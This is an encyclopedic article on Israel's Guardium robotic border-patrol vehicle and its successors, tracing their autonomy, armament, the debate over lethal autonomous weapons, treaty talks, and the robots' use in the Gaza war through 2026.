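The Guardium can fairly be called a "precursor" in the sense that armed patrol vehicles followed it. The army's later Jaguar carries a machine gun, according to Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021). The label is weak if it means that the Guardium brought armies much closer to machines that choose whom to shoot.

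#### The army's assurance

In early 2015, the army told The Jerusalem Post that "in the coming decade" a human operator would always be in the decision-making loop for firepower. It had no plans for robots that could open fire by themselves.

This counts against the idea that the army saw the Guardium as a first step towards autonomous killing. But it was a statement about plans, which a later commander could change, and no outside body was responsible for checking it. It also covered only the decade ending in 2025. The army left the longer term open, as did the commander who wanted a man in the loop for the "initial phases" of Sentry Tech.

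#### Arkin's case for armed machines

Some researchers questioned whether a machine that decides to fire would be worse than a soldier. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that such a machine might obey the laws of war better. A robot need not fear for its own survival, so it has less reason to shoot first. It feels no anger and takes no revenge, and it could report unlawful acts by the soldiers around it. Lin and colleagues adopted Arkin's standard that a robot only has to commit fewer crimes than people do.

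Arkin proposed building the law into the machine through an "ethical governor", which Human Rights Watch described as working in two steps. The robot would first check whether the law or its rules of engagement forbade the attack, and whether its orders required it. If the attack passed both checks, the robot would estimate the military gain and the likely harm to civilians, and fire only if the harm was acceptable under its rules. Arkin thought it was too early to know whether this would work.

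Human Rights Watch objected that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter, because that requires understanding what the person intends. The governor's first step cannot apply any rule about civilians without information about who is a civilian. Lin and colleagues wrote that the army on the Korean border presumed anyone who entered the zone was an enemy, so the sentry did not have to tell friend from foe. No army could safely presume that near the Gaza fence, because farmers worked there.

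The machine's presence can also change how people behave. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that someone facing a robot may not know what to do, and that the robot could mistake fear for a threat. The man who ran from the Guardium's loudspeaker may be an example. He could have run out of guilt or fright, and the operator watching on a screen had to judge which.

Remote control already offers part of what Arkin wanted without letting the machine decide whether to shoot. An operator in a control room is in no danger from the person on the screen, so they don't have to shoot in self-defence and can wait before acting. Arkin's argument still has some merit, because the operator may be angry, tired or prejudiced.

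### The treaty talks in late 2026

No treaty specifically bans or regulates lethal autonomous weapons. States discuss them mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states opposing a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised a report in The Guardian. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's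 *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. They will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

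## The vehicles that replaced it

Two vehicles took over the Guardium's job on the Gaza fence. The Border Protector, a Ford pickup that soldiers drove from a control room, entered service in February 2016. The army introduced the Jaguar, a six-wheeled robot with a machine gun, in 2021. G-NIUS also built several other vehicles, but there is little sign that the army used them much.

### The other G-NIUS vehicles

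The Guardium-LS, the supply carrier with the 1.2-ton load, could follow a squad of soldiers by itself in what G-NIUS called "mule mode", according to *G-NIUS Unveils Guardium LS*, an item from the defence trade publisher Shephard. Soldiers could also control it from a portable terminal. G-NIUS said it was delivering the original Guardium to the army but did not mention any orders for the LS.

The company reused the name AvantGuard for its next vehicle. Elbit's AvantGuard of 2005 had been a Tomcar with a gun on top. The new one combined the Guardium's driving kit with a different vehicle, the Tactical Amphibious Ground Support (TAGS). Its main task was finding roadside bombs, for which it could carry ground-penetrating radar and a jammer. It could also follow a soldier on foot. Shephard's *G-NIUS’ Avantguard unmanned ground combat vehicle delivered to IDF* reports the delivery but gives no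 quantity. Defense Update (2010) photographed a TAGS with a remote weapon station and wrote that the army was "exploring" armed vehicles of this sort, so the delivery was probably for trials.

The Guardium mainly did security work, but its successor, the Nahshon, was also meant to support troops in combat. In September 2009, G-NIUS won a contract to develop it by 2011 under MAFAT and the ground forces, according to Shephard's *G-NIUS, Elbit Systems and IAI JV, to develop Next-Generation UGV* (2009). The company promised a heavier payload, better navigation and "independent decision making", but did not specify which decisions. In 2016, Defense News described the Nahshon as a tracked vehicle that could haul two tons and was meant to be the first in a class of fully autonomous combat machines. The army had operated prototypes by then, but Defense News mentioned no larger order.

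There was also a Mark II, which The Times of Israel said in late 2014 "saw little use", without explaining why. A "Guardium II" shown at an exhibition south of Tel Aviv that November was probably the same model. It isn't clear whether the Mark II was a separate design or another name for one of the vehicles above.

### The Border Protector

The larger vehicle that the army had promised in December 2012 was based on the Ford F-350 pickup. It was due within two years but took more than three. In late 2014 the unit expected its new trucks in early 2015, but testing did not begin until July of that year. The vehicle's name changed from Mark III to Border Patroller to Border Protector. Its maker changed too. The Jerusalem Post credited G-NIUS in early 2015, while BGR named only Elbit in September 2016, after G-NIUS had closed.

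Captain Avidav Goldstein wanted the truck to carry supplies as well as patrol, which would take it off the mapped roads. He expected operating it to be harder than flying a drone, because the truck would encounter fallen trees, loose wires and uneven ground. The army also hoped to use the trucks on the borders with Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon.

#### Who drove it

BGR reports that an operator in a control room drove each truck with a steering wheel, joystick and pedals, although the same article opens by saying that Israel planned to deploy "fully autonomous military vehicles". The operator used four driving cameras and a fifth with a 360-degree view. A soldier could also get in and drive the truck normally.

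At first, the Border Protector drove itself less than the Guardium, which could follow a stored route. The army official in BGR's article said that within a few months the truck would drive towards a point its operator chose on a map, though the operator would still have to steer around obstacles. Fully autonomous driving would come later, and the army declined to give a date.

The improvement may have come quickly. iHLS's *Advanced Weapon System to Be Installed on IDF UGV*, an undated article that appears to be from 2016 or 2017, reports that soldiers could set a destination and the truck would drive there, avoiding obstacles on the way. But much of the article draws on the army's website, which had carried a similar claim about the Guardium that an official later denied, so the claim about obstacles needs better support.

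The truck saved little labour. Two soldiers staffed its control room around the clock, one driving and the other interpreting the pictures. If each pair handled only one truck, the truck needed as many people as the Guardium had.

#### Whether it got a gun

The army promised a gun at least four times, starting with its December 2012 announcement. In late 2014 Goldstein's unit was expecting a remotely controlled machine gun, and The Times of Israel compared its operators to snipers. In September 2016 the trucks were unarmed, but the official expected a gun at the beginning of 2017 and said soldiers would fire it from the control room. iHLS then reported that a weapon was due "within the next few months".

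The best evidence that these dates slipped is *Unmanned vehicles to patrol Israel's borders*, published by Globes on 26 May 2018. It reports that the army had just completed its first trials in which guns on a remotely controlled unmanned vehicle "fired accurately". This wording allows for earlier trials in which the guns missed, but it is hard to reconcile with armed trucks already patrolling the fence.

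The trials used Elbit's Drakonit, which hit targets up to 1.5 kilometres away on a firing range. Globes describes the Drakonit both as a vehicle and as a system to be installed in vehicles. The Drakonit locked on to a suspicious figure and waited for an order from the operations room before firing. Globes also reported that the army was installing it on more of its robot vehicles, some of which were already in service. The Border Protector could have been among them, but no reliable report shows one on patrol with a working gun.

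#### How many there were

The Jewish Press (2016) reported that the army and Elbit were equipping "350" Border Protectors, almost certainly a misreading of the truck's model number. It cited a Fox News report, and BGR's version of that report describes "Ford F-350 pickup trucks" and says the army refused to reveal how many it had. A fleet of 350 would also have meant about seven trucks for every kilometre of the Gaza border.

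### The end of the Mark I

The army does not seem to have announced the original Guardium's retirement. The Jerusalem Post expected the Ford to replace it during 2015. In April 2016, Defense News reported that the army was still operating G-NIUS vehicles on Israel's northern and southern borders, but did not say which models. BGR wrote in September 2016 that the Ford "replaces" the original Guardium.

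The Mark I therefore most likely stopped regular patrols in 2016, perhaps after working alongside the trucks for some months. Later accounts of the border describe the Ford, the armed vehicles tested in 2018 or the Jaguar. None reports a Mark I in use, and any Mark I is very unlikely to remain in service.

### Why G-NIUS closed

G-NIUS closed in April 2016 because it could not find foreign buyers. Its general manager had predicted that other armies would follow the IDF's example, but an Elbit executive told Defense News that there had been "a tremendous amount of interest" but "no business to speak of". Another Israeli executive admitted that the company's hopes of leading a world market had been "excessively premature".

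The Defense Ministry's research money, more than 250 million shekels, had paid for one new model after another, but G-NIUS also needed orders, and it had few even in Israel. The company cited the IDF as a customer when it pitched to foreign armies, but Defense News reported that the IDF was still only running a pilot. Foreign armies would have had reason to wait. Price may have mattered too, since the control system alone could cost millions of dollars, though neither executive mentioned price.

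The two owners, IAI and Elbit, divided the staff of G-NIUS. IAI's employees went back to IAI, while Elbit kept other former G-NIUS employees at its site in Yokneam and went on supporting the army's vehicles. The ministry said both companies could use what G-NIUS had learned in their own robotics work. Elbit continued with the Border Protector and the Drakonit, and IAI later built the Jaguar.

### The Jaguar

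After a full-sized pickup, the army returned to a vehicle close to the Guardium's weight. The six-wheeled Jaguar weighs about 1.5 tons, according to The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard*. IAI developed it with the army in about a year and a half. Its electric motor gives off little heat, which makes it harder to spot with a thermal camera, and it can drive itself to a charging station.

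The Jaguar also does more of the driving itself. Its operators choose a destination, and it works out its own route rather than following a stored path, The Jerusalem Post reported in 2021. *Jaguar* (2021), an article on the IDF's website, adds that the vehicle can detect and bypass obstacles and bumps. G-NIUS had advertised the same ability in 2008. The claim still comes from the army and its supplier rather than from a published test.

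The other large change is that the Jaguar carries a 7.62 mm machine gun, which it can fire while moving. The gun sits on a Pitbull, a remote weapon station whose cameras can detect a person 1.2 kilometres away by day and 800 metres away at night. An operator marks the target on a screen and orders the shot, and the mount adjusts its aim if the target moves. The loudspeaker and distant control room are much like the Guardium's.

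The National Interest also quotes the defence journalist Arie Egozi as writing that the Jaguar could fire by itself in pre-programmed scenarios. But a soldier in an army video said there is "always a person in the control room" who handles a threat. Egozi may have been describing what the maker could supply. In September 2021 an IAI manager told Israel Hayom that the company could make a robot's weapon autonomous but was not offering this to customers. The manager was presenting the REX MK II, a larger four-wheeled robot that can carry two machine guns, wounded soldiers or supplies.

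Someone might capture the gun on an armed robot near a fence, a risk that an unarmed buggy did not pose. The IDF says the Jaguar can self-destruct. The Jerusalem Post reported that it sends its position to a drone so that the army can destroy it from the air, and The National Interest mentions a device that disables its sensitive parts. The Jaguar may have all three features, or some of these reports may describe the same one.

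In April 2021 the army was still introducing the Jaguar to its Gaza Division. Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* later reported the army's first confirmation that it was using the vehicle on the border. According to The National Interest, the plan was for Jaguars to take over enough routine patrols to free a battalion. It is not known whether they ever did, or how large the fleet is.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

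There seems to be no reliable account of what the border robots did when Hamas broke through the fence on 7 October 2023. The closest thing is an unnamed officer's remark to the Israeli news outlet N12, repeated by The Jerusalem Post: "There were two robots patrolling the barrier whenever journalists came." The officer said the robots otherwise did nothing.

The officer was criticising the "smart barrier", the army's name for the rebuilt fence and its sensors, and did not say which robots these were. The remark is about the period before the attack, not the day itself. It contradicts the army's 2021 statement that a robot watched the border 24 hours a day, but that statement was publicity for a vehicle still entering service. The remark suggests that the robots were few and did little, though the word of one anonymous officer is not conclusive.

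There is better evidence about other equipment. The Conversation reported that the attackers used drones to disable communication towers and remote-controlled machine guns. According to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, all three observation balloons had stopped working weeks earlier, and the attackers also knocked out communications at army bases. Operators need a working link to the control room to fire a Jaguar's gun. If that link ran through the same towers and bases, even a Jaguar beside a breach would probably have been of little use that morning.

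Cohen (2024) wrote in *Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots* that the attack had strengthened doubts in Israel about relying on such technology. But the army used far more ground robots in the war that followed, mostly for work the Guardium had never done.

### Bulldozers and troop carriers

#### The Panda

The Panda is an armoured D9 bulldozer with a robotic kit from ELTA, a division of IAI. It opens routes, digs up buried explosives and demolishes buildings, often at the head of a force, where it draws most of the fire. The army has had it since 2022 and used it from the first day of the Gaza war, according to Ynetnews' *IDF introduces array of unmanned weapons in Gaza war*. In the summer of 2024 the Defense Ministry ordered more conversion kits for about 100 million shekels ($26 million), according to Calcalist's *Robots of war*. The order was worth two-fifths of all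 the research money G-NIUS had received.

Operators used to sit 3 to 5 kilometres away. By June 2026 they could work from tens of kilometres away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines*. That September IAI showed journalists a Panda bulldozer whose operator, it said, was thousands of kilometres away. The demonstration took place at the company's own site, without radio jamming or enemy fire.

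*Meet Panda, IDF's driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (Shahaf, 2026) describes the controls as a rugged tablet and something like a PlayStation controller, so the comparison G-NIUS made in 2008 is now fairly literal. The operator can steer the Panda or assign it a whole task, such as driving to a point, clearing a route or building an earth bank to set dimensions. The project's head at ELTA called this autonomy the Panda's "major advantage". But an earlier TRT World article reported that humans operated the vehicles and that autonomy was for future versions. Public reports don't show how often soldiers in combat assign the Panda a task instead of steering it.

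#### The M113

The M113 is an American troop carrier from the 1960s whose armour is too thin for present-day fighting. The army had been about to sell thousands for scrap. Remote-driving kits made them useful again, and soldiers call the converted vehicles Iron Beasts.

Only a few of these vehicles were in service in August 2024, according to Calcalist. By June 2026 there were several hundred, and thousands more were waiting to be converted, which takes several weeks per vehicle. Several hundred is already far more than any number reported for the Guardium.

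The carriers were first used to take food and ammunition to troops deep in Gaza. The army also began to use them as bombs. Palestinians told Calcalist that soldiers loaded carriers with explosives, sent them up to buildings and detonated them, and Middle East Eye cited soldiers' testimonies of the practice from as early as July 2024. In September 2025, before its ground offensive in Gaza City, the army was demolishing buildings this way on an "industrial scale", according to Israeli Army Radio. By then a carrier could drop its charge and drive away before the explosion.

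JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*, which carried the radio's report, says M113s replaced the Pandas because there was too much expensive damage to the bulldozers. The replacement can only apply to clearing explosives, since the army was still using the Panda heavily in 2026. The army credited the tactic with neutralising thousands of explosive charges and saving many soldiers. The same machines also demolish buildings, and the army's estimate does not include the harm to the people who lived in them.

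#### The robots and their operators in late 2026

On 4 November 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that robots now frequently entered battle areas before soldiers did, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. Later that month *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים*, from ערוץ 7, the Hebrew service of Israel National News, described the army's robotics unit. Its soldiers sit kilometres behind the front and use joysticks and screens to control robots that search ground, demolish buildings and kill people. The unit uses them in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank.

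Israel's official total for autonomous systems includes drones, which makes the ground fleet sound larger than it is. In December 2025 a senior MAFAT official said Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems" in what the official called the first robotics war (Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025)). Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’*, a report on the same speech, mentions tens of thousands of hours of data from drones but only thousands from ground robots.

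### Which of them descend from the Guardium

The G-NIUS models and the Border Protector descend directly from the Guardium. G-NIUS built its models around the Guardium's technology or its experience with the vehicle, and the unit that operated the Guardium also drove the Border Protector, a Ford. The Jaguar is less closely linked: it patrols the same fence, and its builder, IAI, had owned half of G-NIUS, but neither IAI nor the army has said that the Jaguar uses the Guardium's software. The Panda shares little with the Guardium beyond a part-owner of its maker and the aim of keeping soldiers out of danger.

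| Vehicle | Link to the Guardium | Driving | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardium-LS | Direct | Remote, or following a squad | None mentioned |
| AvantGuard (TAGS) | Direct | Remote, or following a soldier | Remote weapon station on a display vehicle |
| Nahshon | Direct | Meant to be fully autonomous | Not specified |
| Border Protector | Direct | Remote at first, later to a point on a map | Planned, never confirmed in service |
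| Jaguar | Same task, related maker | Plans its own route | 7.62 mm machine gun |
| Panda | Mainly shared purpose | Remote, or by assigned task | None reported |
| Converted M113 | Shared purpose, possibly technology | Remote | Explosives, perhaps guns |

The M113's lineage is the hardest to trace. The armoured carriers that took supplies into Gaza in 2014 used the Guardium's remote-driving technology, and converted M113s did the same job a decade later. In 2018 Globes reported that Elbit's Drakonit was also being installed mainly in armoured carriers. But the M113 was also the test vehicle for Carmel, a separate army programme on autonomous driving that IAI won the right to continue in 2021 (Lappin, *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*). The kits in today's carriers could come from either line of development, or from both.
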